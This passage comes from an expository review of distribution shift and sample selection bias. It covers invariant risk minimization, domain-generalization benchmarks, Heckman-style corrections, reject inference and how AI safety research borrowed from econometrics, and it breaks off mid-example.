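We would expect this pattern if sites differ through many small, unrelated causes that affect both recorded and unrecorded traits. An analyst can use it to choose the width of the interval for a new site, which the sensitivity models for trials leave to judgement. The pattern may be less dependable where one large difference dominates. For example, if two cities had identical borrowers but different payment systems, this measure would make it look safe to predict results in one from the other.

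### Missing variables or context

The poor record of adjustment has two possible explanations. Researchers may have measured the wrong variables, in which case better questionnaires would fix the problem. Or an effect may depend on so many local circumstances acting together that no list of variables would capture them, which is roughly what we would expect from Cronbach's and Cartwright's arguments.

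A good deal of evidence supports the first. Most studies record age, sex, race and schooling because they are easy to ask about, not because they influence the effect. Hotz and colleagues predicted results more accurately when they had earnings histories. Even so, a trial can provide evidence that effects vary without allowing usable predictions for individual patients. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026) illustrate this with another HIV trial, ACTG 175, in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*. If recorded traits barely predict the effect within a trial, weighting by them will barely change the estimate for other places.

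Other evidence suggests that the important variables often describe places. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2015) studied a natural experiment that occurs worldwide. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, and since a child's sex is close to random, researchers can use this to study how family size affects mothers' employment. The paper used 166 replications from censuses going back to 1960. Accounting for characteristics of the country and period reduced the errors in predicting effects elsewhere more than accounting for characteristics of individual families did. Differences in implementation cannot explain this result, because no agency delivers the treatment.

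An experiment in Kenya shows how much a programme's effect can depend on who runs it. Tessa Bold and others (2018), in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, randomly varied who hired extra teachers on short contracts. Pupils' test scores rose when an international charity did the hiring but did not change when the government offered identical contracts. Recorded differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The government's programme had delays and interrupted salaries after political opposition to the reform.

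These findings are evidence against adjusting for individual traits alone, but they don't establish that the relevant differences in context can't be listed and measured. A researcher could record a country's income, an area's environmentalism and whether salaries are paid late. Investigators who looked for a cause have generally been able to name one, but only after seeing the results. To predict the result of the Kenyan reform, an analyst would have had to think of late salaries among dozens of other possibilities, and to have data from places both with and without them.

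To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need randomized trials of one programme in many places, with data on both the people and the places. A lender with 60 branches could test reminders in all of them, use the results from 40 to predict the effects in the other 20, and record those predictions before looking at the remaining results. It should choose the 20 at random, since Allcott's results show that predictions from self-selected early sites can mislead. Suppose the lender subtracts sampling error and finds that the true effects in the 20 branches have a variance of 16. If predictions from borrowers' traits leave 14 of this unexplained, and adding branch features such as the payment system reduces that to 3, the problem was missing variables. If the unexplained variance stays near 14 whatever the lender adds, context becomes the better explanation, although a critic could always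 propose another variable.

Repeating the trial in the same branches a year later would also help. If each branch's effect stays the same, something lasting about the branch or its borrowers is responsible and worth identifying. If effects vary as much from year to year as they do between branches, the branches' fixed characteristics won't predict them, and the lender would do better to run a small trial wherever it plans to send reminders.

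## Testing invariant predictors on new data

Methods that learn invariant predictors are meant to spare analysts from guessing which local circumstances matter. Since 2020, researchers have worked out when these methods can succeed and tested them on many real datasets.

### How many environments are enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which every case has a label and two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of environmental features to the label varies. Suppose there are d environmental features and the inputs are a linear mixture of all the features. With unlimited data, invariant risk minimization then finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d training environments. If there are d or fewer, some rule that uses environmental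 features will generally pass the invariance test with a lower training error, so the method selects that rule instead.

This happens because unstable features can add up to something that looks stable. Suppose an algorithm must tell cows from camels, and scores each photograph for grass and fencing. The table gives the average scores for cows. The averages for camels are the same with a minus sign, and scores are equally spread out in every country.

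| Cows in | Grass | Fencing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A rule that adds grass to fencing looks invariant in data from the first two countries, though it will fail for a cow on a beach. The rule also fails in the third country, and no other weighting of the two features works in all three. But photographs have far more than two such features, and several standard image datasets have only four environments.

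The results are worse for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on cases like those in the training environments and all features on other cases. With many environmental features, it matches the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data, so its penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinary model, and if the relationship between the environmental features and the outcome is strongly reversed there, it is wrong about 97% of the time. The proof shows that the objective cannot rule out such a predictor, but it does not show that training would find one.

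### A weaker test than intended

The practical penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the error, so it is a weaker test than the ideal version of invariant risk minimization. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this can matter by reducing the coloured digits to two signals, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

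| Method | Loss in the training environments | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal invariant risk minimization | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical penalty, strictly enforced | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Here the practical penalty produces a rule that relies on colour more than the rule from ordinary training does. The rule is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors offset each other, so scaling the predictions would not improve them, and the rule passes the penalty's test. Adding training environments makes no difference as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each.

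When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on this problem, the penalty did about as well as ordinary training. They also found that strictly enforcing invariance is fragile, because chance alone makes every useful rule look slightly unstable in a finite sample, and the only rule that passes may be one that always predicts zero.

They also show that if the environments belong to a family that varies smoothly enough with some underlying quantity, the ideal version can use almost any two of them to find every relation that is stable across the whole family. But nobody has a practical way to compute the ideal version for large networks.

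### Ordinary training with equal tuning

Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for their method partly by its accuracy in the test environment, but ran ordinary training without any such tuning. To make a fairer comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, and compared nine training methods on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

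They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. One uses data from the test environment, and they did not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
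| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Under the last rule, invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training only because of the coloured digits, where it scored 70.2% against 58.5%. On the other six datasets, it was 1.8 points behind on average.

Under the first rule, both methods scored about 52% on the coloured digits. A network that relies on colour does better on held-back training data, so the rule selects settings that let the network use colour. To choose well, an analyst must either have data from the target or know that colour will mislead, knowledge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

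Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed the strong performance of ordinary training to large networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring the training images). They described augmentation as a way of removing features. A network trained on the same animal in many colours learns to ignore colour, though here too a person decides which features it should ignore.

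### Causal features in new domains

Experts may be able to pick out stable features where algorithms fail. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research to judge which features cause the outcome. In predicting diabetes, for example, they classed education, sex, marital status and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity and exercise as only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change them, and high blood pressure as an effect.

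They tuned many kinds of model on each group of features and selected the best by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones, within statistical error. Using only causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains, except in one task where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had recorded such effects.

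In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give an idea of the margins by using the same groups of features with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

| Features | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguable causes, and the remaining features add only 0.3 points. The theoretical guarantee for causal predictors requires all the direct causes, and the strict group had only four or five features in many tasks, so it is a poor test of the theory. The broader group, which adds the arguable causes, is a better test, but it did not beat using all the features either.

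Algorithms did no better than the experts. Invariant risk minimization and four related methods could run on only eight tasks, because the others had too few training domains or too little data. These methods did not improve on ordinary models given the arguably causal features in any of the eight. Invariant causal prediction selected any features as causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

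To check whether a few misclassified features could explain this, they tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

### Which part of the distribution changes

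Causal predictors have the best chance when P(x) changes drastically and the mechanism behind y stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined how often that happens in census and traffic data. They divided each loss of accuracy into parts using a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of cases of kind x in the source and the target. The analyst weights cases towards a shared population proportional to

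p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which consists mainly of kinds that are common in both places. Within this population, any accuracy lost by switching from source outcomes to target outcomes must come from P(y\|x). The analyst attributes the rest to P(x).

| Prediction task, source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
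| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift artificially, by resampling. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in P(y\|x) accounted for over half of the loss. Covariate shift alone therefore described most of these cases poorly. Covariate shift may suit images better, because a picture usually contains everything needed to label it.

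Liu and colleagues suspected that the income model was missing variables. When they added a person's ability to speak English, the drop in performance from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. As with the loan officer's written impression, including one more variable made P(y\|x) nearly the same in both places. They found this variable by using Puerto Rican data to study where the model failed.

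Nastl and Hardt suggested that using every feature may work because, if domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all. These results complicate that suggestion, since it cannot be the explanation where P(y\|x) changes a lot. However, Liu and colleagues' 169 pairs had large losses, so they are not typical.

*When Shift Happens* (2025), an earlier version of Reddy and colleagues' work, offers another explanation, which is that hidden causes of both the features and the outcome vary between environments. Suppose that borrowers on a given income repay 90% of the time if their families are wealthy and 60% otherwise. At that income, 75% of borrowers will repay in a city where half the families are wealthy, and 63% in a city where a tenth are. A model trained in the first city on income alone will predict 75% in both. A borrower's type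 of phone doesn't cause repayment, but if it indicates family wealth, a model that uses it can adjust to the second city. In such cases, discarding non-causal features makes predictions less stable.

### Objections to the tests

Defenders of invariant prediction say the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors argue that such datasets lack the harmful shifts in misleading features that the methods are meant to withstand. For example, a network that identifies cows by the grass around them will still do well if cows appear on grass in every environment.

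The pattern is far from universal. In Liu and colleagues' data, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for the artificial age shift, but only 19% for California and Puerto Rico. It can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found coherent groups of test images within standard benchmarks for which the pattern breaks down. They used an algorithm to search for such groups, so the finding doesn't show how often a user would meet these failures.

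This objection seems right about what the benchmarks can show, but it doesn't show that invariant methods would outperform the alternatives on better benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt reasonably ask proponents of invariant methods to produce real datasets where they do. They mention two candidates, both about predicting patient deaths, one of them across a change in a hospital's record system.

Another objection is that DomainBed reports average accuracy across environments, whereas invariant predictors are meant to limit the error in the worst one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a causal method that was only competitive with its rivals on average but had the highest accuracy in the worst environment. The paper also reports that choosing settings by tests of independence worked better than choosing them by validation accuracy, which partly answers the problem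 DomainBed exposed. Accuracy in the worst environment should matter to a lender that would fail if one branch made huge losses, while a lender that can spread losses across branches may prefer the method with the better average.

Pretraining makes the results harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's protocol for not specifying how pretrained weights may be used, since these weights can leak information about the test environment. The problem is greater for models trained on much of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that these models' training data may include the test domains. A model that has seen millions of sketches can classify sketches without generalizing to a new domain, so its accuracy on them is not evidence of how it would perform in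 environments that are missing from the web.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y\|X$-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts between places and uses a language model to turn each table row into numerical features. These features improved adaptation when P(y\|x) changed. The paper cautions that source data may provide little information about the target in such cases.

### A few labels from the target

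Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, report that ordinary training on all the available features still frequently outperforms causal methods on realistic benchmarks. One reason they give is that the invariant features usually can't be identified from the source environments. The other is that even when they can be, they may predict poorly in the target environment.

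Their proposal uses prior knowledge to narrow down the candidate prediction rules and data from the target population to choose among them. Suppose doctors want to predict skin cancer in a new population from its causes and two symptoms. They know that one symptom differs between the populations and are unsure about the other. They therefore consider two rules, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the doubtful symptom. They can fit both to plentiful source data, then choose between them using a few labelled patients from the target.

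Kostin and colleagues proved when this works for linear regression. If Δ is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the next best, the number of labelled target cases needed to tell them apart is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, so halving the gap doubles the number. In a favourable case with 20 variables and a permitted excess error of 0.01, learning from target data alone takes on the order of 20/0.01, or 2,000, labelled cases, while choosing among good candidates takes on the order of 20. These figures ignore constants and assume that source data are plentiful and that one candidate is as good as the best rule for the target.

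Large shifts in the mechanisms tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the target differs greatly from the source. When the gap is too small for the number of labels available, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the candidates, even with unlimited source data.

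## What machine learning took from econometrics and statistics

Some machine-learning researchers borrowed solutions to selection problems from econometrics and statistics. Others rediscovered results, apparently without knowing that statisticians already had them. Citations help distinguish borrowing from rediscovery, though a missing citation is weak evidence that a researcher had not read the earlier work.

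### Heckman's method in a mailing contest

An early and explicit case of borrowing is *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001), which credits its treatment of selection bias to Heckman. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, offered the paper to readers of a data-mining newsletter who had data like this. It used records from a 1998 contest about whom a charity should ask for money by post. Each letter cost $0.68 and about 5% of people gave, so the expected profit from writing to someone with traits x is

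P(gives|x) · (average gift of people with traits x who give) − $0.68

Someone with a 5% chance of giving is worth a letter only if such people's gifts average more than $13.60.

The charity knew the size of a gift only for people who had given, and these donors were not typical of its mailing list. Heckman would fit a probit model for whether a person gives, then a linear regression for the amount with the extra term λ. Zadrozny and Elkan kept the two steps but replaced the methods, according to Aurora's slides on their paper. They estimated the probability of giving with a decision tree or naive Bayes (a classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class). They then used a nonlinear method to predict the amount from that probability, the person's last gift and their average past gift.

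Zadrozny and Elkan also used Heckman's procedure for an easier problem than his. Heckman added λ so that the other coefficients would describe all women, including those without jobs. The charity's formula uses the average gift among people who give, which can be estimated directly from donors' records, so the charity did not need to know what nondonors would have given. The estimated probability of giving was just another useful input for predicting the size of a gift, for example if people who seldom give send larger cheques.

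### Zadrozny's four cases

In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) described four ways selection can depend on a classifier's inputs x and label y, and matched three of them to the categories used for missing data.

| Selection depends on | Missing-data category | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither x nor y | Missing completely at random | The lender approves loans by lottery |
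| x only | Missing at random | Case A |
| y only | None given | A researcher collects more files on defaulters |
| Possibly both x and y | Missing not at random | Case B |

Zadrozny wrote that economists usually assume the last of these because they want a model of how y really depends on x, so they leave out of x any variable that affects only selection. A developer who only wants accurate predictions can include those variables. For example, a model that predicts a treatment's side effects should include everything doctors consider when they choose whom to treat, even traits that don't influence side effects. Selection then depends on x alone, which she concluded was the most important case for classifiers.

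The argument works if the doctors' reasons are on record, just as writing down the loan officer's impression solved the lender's problem. It does not help with unrecorded reasons, which were Heckman's main concern. Zadrozny acknowledged that her assumption might be false but argued that it was more realistic than the usual assumption of no selection at all, which is true but a low standard.

She also thought the last case was hopeless unless the analyst had further variables that fully explained selection. Her account left out the possibility of relying on assumptions about the errors instead, as Heckman's model does.

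### Which methods selection affects

Zadrozny called a learning method local if, with unlimited data, its output depends only on P(y|x), and global if it also depends on P(x). Selection on the inputs changes P(x) but not P(y|x), so it should affect only global methods. She classed logistic regression as local because it models P(y|x) directly. Decision trees she considered global, because they choose each split by the mix of labels on either side, and that mix depends on how common different inputs are.

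To test this, she used US census records and made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data, but kept the test data unbiased.

| Method | Class | Result as the biased training set grew |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Local | Its disadvantage against unbiased training shrank |
| Naive Bayes | Global | Its error rose |
| Support vector machine that tolerates some training errors | Global | Its error fell, but the disadvantage remained |
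| Decision tree | Global | It performed very well, to Zadrozny's surprise |

Zadrozny suggested that selection had distorted the tree's choice of splits but not the estimates at the ends of its branches.

A year later she co-wrote a correction with Fan, Davidson and colleagues. *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias* argued that any of these methods can be local or global, depending on the dataset. A method is local on a given dataset if it can represent the true relation between x and y, and global otherwise. This is close to Shimodaira's result from 2000 that weights help only when the model is wrong. Neither this paper nor her earlier one cites him, so it looks like a rediscovery.

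Fan and colleagues also tested classifiers on newsgroup posts, training on earlier posts and testing on later ones. A decision tree had an error rate of 20.3% in telling posts about the Middle East from posts about guns, compared with 10.5% when they mixed the dates. Logistic regression's error rate changed by no more than half a percentage point in any of six tasks, which is weak support for the claim that it can be global.

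They argued that selection in these data depended only on the inputs, because each newsgroup made up the same share of the training and test sets. Equal shares don't establish this. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants, and half of each group would repay. The lender approves 75% of salaried repayers and self-employed defaulters, but 25% of everyone else. Half of the approved applicants will repay, the same share as among all applicants, but selection has raised the repayment rate among salaried applicants from 50% to 75%.

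### The correction theorem

According to Zadrozny's bias correction theorem, a developer can recover the average loss in the target by weighting each selected case by P(S=1)/P(S=1|x), the importance weight derived earlier. The theorem assumes that selection depends only on x and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. Horvitz and Thompson had used the same principle for surveys in 1952. Zadrozny did not cite them, but she noted that her correction resembled weighting methods for missing data and cited Roderick Little and Rubin's textbook.

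She recommended drawing a new training set in which each example's chance of inclusion is proportional to its weight, so that developers could use the correction with any learning algorithm. She also pointed out that testing needs weights even when training does not. Even when a model is right about every group of applicants, its average error will be misleading if the test data contain the groups in the wrong proportions.

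She illustrated the correction with the charity's donors, whose gifts averaged $15.62. She selected 30% of donors from the lower income levels and 90% from the higher ones, and repeated this 1,000 times. The unweighted averages were consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on $15.62, with slightly more variance.

### Weights from unlabelled data

In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006), Huang, Smola and colleagues used "sample selection bias" and "covariate shift" as two names for one problem. Their first example was breast cancer screening, where the women who attend have a lower risk because earlier tests found nothing. They recognized that this distorts P(y|x) as well as P(x), but they called the general problem unsolvable and assumed that P(y|x) stays the same.

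Machine-learning researchers kept the economists' term "sample selection bias" but set aside the case Heckman developed his method for. Hein (2008), in *Binary classification under sample selection bias*, observed that the field had concentrated on covariate shift. Some researchers merged the two terms, but Amos Storkey's opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009) has separate sections on sample selection bias and covariate shift.

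Huang and colleagues' method, kernel mean matching, finds weights without estimating selection probabilities. The lender in case A has 450 salaried and 150 self-employed borrowers, while its applicants are half and half. Weights of 2/3 and 2 make the weighted share of salaried borrowers 50%, so the two averages match. The general version chooses weights βᵢ for m training cases to

minimize ‖ (1/m) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m′) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

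where x′ⱼ are m′ unlabelled cases from the target and Φ(x) is a list of features computed from x. The weights must lie between 0 and a chosen limit, and their average must be close to 1. If the list contained only income, the method would match average income and nothing else. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, can stand in for an infinitely long list. With a suitable kernel, all the averages match only if the two distributions are identical.

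In 23 tests with artificial selection, kernel mean matching always did better than no weighting and was the most accurate of three methods in 13. It helped even when selection depended only on the label, as in a test that sampled 90% of malignant tumours and 10% of benign ones. This is probably because the recorded measurements nearly determine the diagnosis, so selecting on the label is almost the same as selecting on the inputs. We should not expect the same benefit in lending, where similar applicants often have different outcomes.

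Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, asked how much a developer loses by estimating the weights badly. A simple method is to sort cases into k kinds and divide the number selected by the number in the population for each kind, as the lender does with approvals and applications. For a broad class of learning algorithms, the difference in error between using estimated and perfect weights is, with high probability, at most about

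c · B² · √(log k / n₀)

B is the largest inverse selection probability, n₀ is the number of population records for the rarest kind of case in the training data, and c depends mainly on the algorithm. If the lowest approval rate falls from 10% to 1%, B² grows a hundredfold, and keeping the bound the same would take 10,000 times as many records of the rarest kind. The actual loss may be much smaller, since this is only an upper limit.

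Cortes and colleagues also tested the methods on nine datasets. Compared with no weighting, weights based on groups of similar cases reduced the error on all nine, but kernel mean matching increased it on four. For California house prices, the error rose from 0.395 to 0.595. Kernel mean matching did worse on these four even though the researchers had deliberately chosen forms of selection for which ideal weights help a lot. They knew of no principled way to tune it on held-out data, because it produces weights only for the training cases.

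### Selection on the label returns

Some researchers kept working on the harder case, in which selection depends on the label itself. *A Method for Inferring Label Sampling Mechanisms in Semi-Supervised Learning*, by Rosset, Zhu and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as Zadrozny's paper. It considers customers whose willingness to answer a satisfaction survey depends on how satisfied they are. Its method uses the fact that the labelled cases, when correctly weighted, must reproduce averages that are known for all customers.

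Suppose loan officers approve a share p₁ of the people who would repay and p₀ of those who would not, whatever their job. Among 1,000 applicants, 500 of them salaried, the lender sees 480 repaid loans and 120 defaults. Of these, 320 and 30 were to salaried people. Then

480/p₁ + 120/p₀ = 1,000

320/p₁ + 30/p₀ = 500

The solution is p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.3, so 480/0.8 = 600 applicants would repay. In case B, approval also depends on employment, and the same equations imply that −500 applicants would repay. The lender at least learns that its model of selection is wrong. To allow for both influences, the lender would have to find four approval rates, but employment alone supplies only two equations.

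Rosset and colleagues did not use Heckman's model because it requires a complete probability model of selection and outcome together, which rules out methods such as decision trees. In a test on house prices, their weights reduced the squared error by about 15%, as much as the true weights did, but the researchers had assumed the correct form of selection.

Hein, who cites both Heckman and Manski, showed that some selection on the label need not change a yes-or-no classifier's predictions, which depend only on whether P(y|x) is above or below one half. In case B, selection does change the prediction for self-employed applicants, since 60% of those approved repay but only 40% of all of them would. If the lender knew that the officer approves 45% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, it could correct this by raising its threshold for self-employed applicants from 50%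 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20), or 69%.

### Reject inference and selective labels

Lenders called this problem reject inference, because they had to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid. In "Can Reject Inference Ever Work?" (1993), David Hand and W. E. Henley concluded that it could not without further assumptions or information. A common approach is to train a model on approved applicants, use it to predict the outcomes of rejected ones, then retrain on everyone. In case B the model would predict that 60% of the 350 rejected self-employed applicants would repay, when the true figure is 31%, and retraining on those predictions would repeat the error.

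Andrew Smith and Elkan connected this problem to machine learning in 2004. According to Fan and colleagues, Smith and Elkan used graphs to show how selection can depend on recorded variables, unrecorded variables and the label, and reviewed methods from statistics and econometrics for each case.

The problem became more prominent in machine learning through research on bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them, and judges notice things that the data don't record. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues called this the selective labels problem. Their solution, contraction, relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges being more lenient than others.

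The two loan officers from the section on bounds show how it works. The lenient officer approved 375 of 500 applications, with 100 defaults, and the strict one approved 225 of 500, with 50 defaults. The lender uses its model to reject the 150 riskiest of the lenient officer's loans, which leaves 225. If fewer than 50 of these defaulted, then apart from chance the model chose better than the strict officer. This comparison requires no guesses about rejected applicants. However, it tests the model together with the lenient officer, who had already screened out 125 people, so the model might do worse alone.

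In 2018 the same five researchers, among them the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, published a larger study of bail in New York City. In their simulation, using a model to make bail decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. No court had used the model, so these figures depend on how well the researchers dealt with the missing outcomes.

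Others have gone back to Heckman's equations. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) starts from William Greene's version of the selection model for outcomes such as yes or no. On census data, Greene's model was barely more accurate than ignoring selection (63% against 62%). Adding guessed labels for the unlabelled cases raised accuracy to between 70% and 86%. But the researchers had hidden the labels of people with 12 or fewer years of education. Education is a recorded variable, so the test used selection on observables. It doesn't show that guessed labels would work in case B, where they fail for the reason just given.

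*On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) presents an algorithm meant to choose variables that affect selection but not the outcome. The algorithm chooses them based on how well the resulting model fits and on the estimated correlation between the errors of its selection and outcome equations. This avoids a computationally demanding search, but a good fit cannot establish that a variable has no direct effect on the outcome.

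Researchers have also adopted the more cautious methods. In *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias*, Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel (2021) choose the treatment rule with the best worst-case result over a range of possible selection processes. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) apply sensitivity analysis for omitted variables, a method long familiar to econometricians, to the language model GPT-4.1.

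### A ledger

| Idea | Earlier version | Borrowed, rediscovered or new |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step prediction of donations | Heckman's estimator | Borrowed with credit, for an easier problem |
| Zadrozny's correction theorem | Horvitz and Thompson's survey weights | Partly borrowed, through the missing-data literature |
| Local and global methods, as Fan and colleagues revised them | Shimodaira's theorem | Apparently rediscovered |
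| Kernel mean matching | Survey weights that match known population totals, used since the 1940s | Borrowed the weights from Shimodaira; matching whole distributions with kernels was new |
| Bounds on the cost of badly estimated weights | Statistical work on estimated selection probabilities | New for this class of learning algorithms |
| Contraction | Economists' use of lenient and strict judges as instruments | Borrowed, with economists among the authors |
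| Weights that depend on features a network is still learning | No close equivalent | New |

Much of what was new in the machine learning work came from the kind of data it used. Heckman had a few recorded traits for each woman, whereas Huang and colleagues tested their method on just 102 tissue samples, about half of them from tumours, with 12,600 gene measurements for each. No analyst could sort such samples into groups and count them. For images, methods such as Fang and colleagues' weighting and invariant risk minimization have to learn their own features.

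Learned features also make it harder to examine the old assumption that selection depends only on the features. A lender can ask its loan officers whether they consider anything besides employment, but it can't usefully ask them whether their decisions depend only on the 500 numbers that a network computes from an application.

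## What AI safety research took from this work

A lender that trains a model on approved loans and a laboratory that trains an AI system before releasing it both need good results on cases that their data leave out. AI safety researchers recognized this shared problem early. The best evidence that they drew on the older work is a citation or a method they adopted. A similar idea without a citation is weaker evidence, since two groups with the same problem may solve it separately.

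### An agenda from 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included distributional shift among five research problems for the field. Their example is a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then uses them in an office. They wanted systems that usually perform well in new conditions and detect when they are performing badly. Some of the researchers had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings make errors on noisy ones with high confidence.

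They first discuss importance weighting as a remedy, citing Shimodaira. They note that the weights can have very large or even infinite variance unless the source and target distributions are close. They also object that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without outcomes from the target, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

They consider some other assumptions easier to test, such as P(x|y) staying fixed while P(y) changes. In the earlier fraud example, 80% of fraudsters and 10% of honest applicants left out their employer's phone number. If those two rates are fixed, the share of all forms without a number must lie between 10% and 80%. A lender that found 90% would know the assumption was false, even without knowing which applicants were fraudsters.

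Their largest debt is to econometrics, for what they call partially specified models. Suppose that

y = w·x + v

and that v averages zero for every x, with no other assumption about its distribution. This is enough to identify w, and w still gives the best predictions of this form, by squared error, if P(x) changes. Amodei and colleagues credit econometricians with most of the development of such models. They cite Lars Hansen on the generalized method of moments, and Denis Sargan, Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin on instrumental variables and related methods.

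"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Jerzy Neyman, Donald Rubin and Pearl on counterfactual reasoning and suggests that distributional shift is a kind of counterfactual, but it doesn't use any of the results on transportability. Its 170 references leave out Manski, Campbell, Bareinboim and Zadrozny. They also leave out Heckman, although his work concerns selected samples, in which the error term in a regression may not average zero for every value of the inputs.

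The agenda's reference for the method of moments looks like a mistake. It is a chapter called "Networks and economic life" by Walter Powell and Laurel Smith-Doerr, from a handbook of economic sociology. A related paper from the same year has a nearly identical list of citations, but with a chapter on semiparametric models by J. L. Powell, the economist who removed Heckman's selection term by comparing pairs of people. The agenda probably named the wrong Powell, and so came close to citing the literature on selection models.

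### Estimating errors without labels

Steinhardt and Liang (2016) wrote that related paper, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. Steinhardt was also an author of the agenda. They asked how a developer could estimate a model's error in a target population without knowing the outcome of any case there. They assumed that the inputs divide into three parts, or views, that are independent of each other once the true label is fixed. They did not assume covariate shift or that the target resembled the source.

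For example, a lender might predict repayment separately from bank statements, an employer's reference and an interview. Suppose that half of all applicants would repay, and that each prediction is equally accurate for people who would repay and people who would not. If two of the predictions have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, then

2 × (how often they agree) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) · (2a₂ − 1)

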